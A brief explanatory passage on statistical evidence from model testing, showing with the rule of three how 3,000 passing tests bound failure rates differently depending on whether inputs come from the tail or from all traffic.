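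Passing tests in the tail is weak evidence about a model's overall failure rate. If a model passes 3,000 tests drawn from the tail, the rule of three limits the tail's failure rate to about 0.1 percent. But without other tests or assumptions about how failures are distributed, the model could fail on all of the other 99 percent of traffic. If the tester instead drew the 3,000 inputs at random from all traffic and saw no failures, the overall failure rate would be limited to about 0.1 percent. However, only about 30 of those inputs would come from the tail, so the tail's failure rate could be as high as 10 percent.
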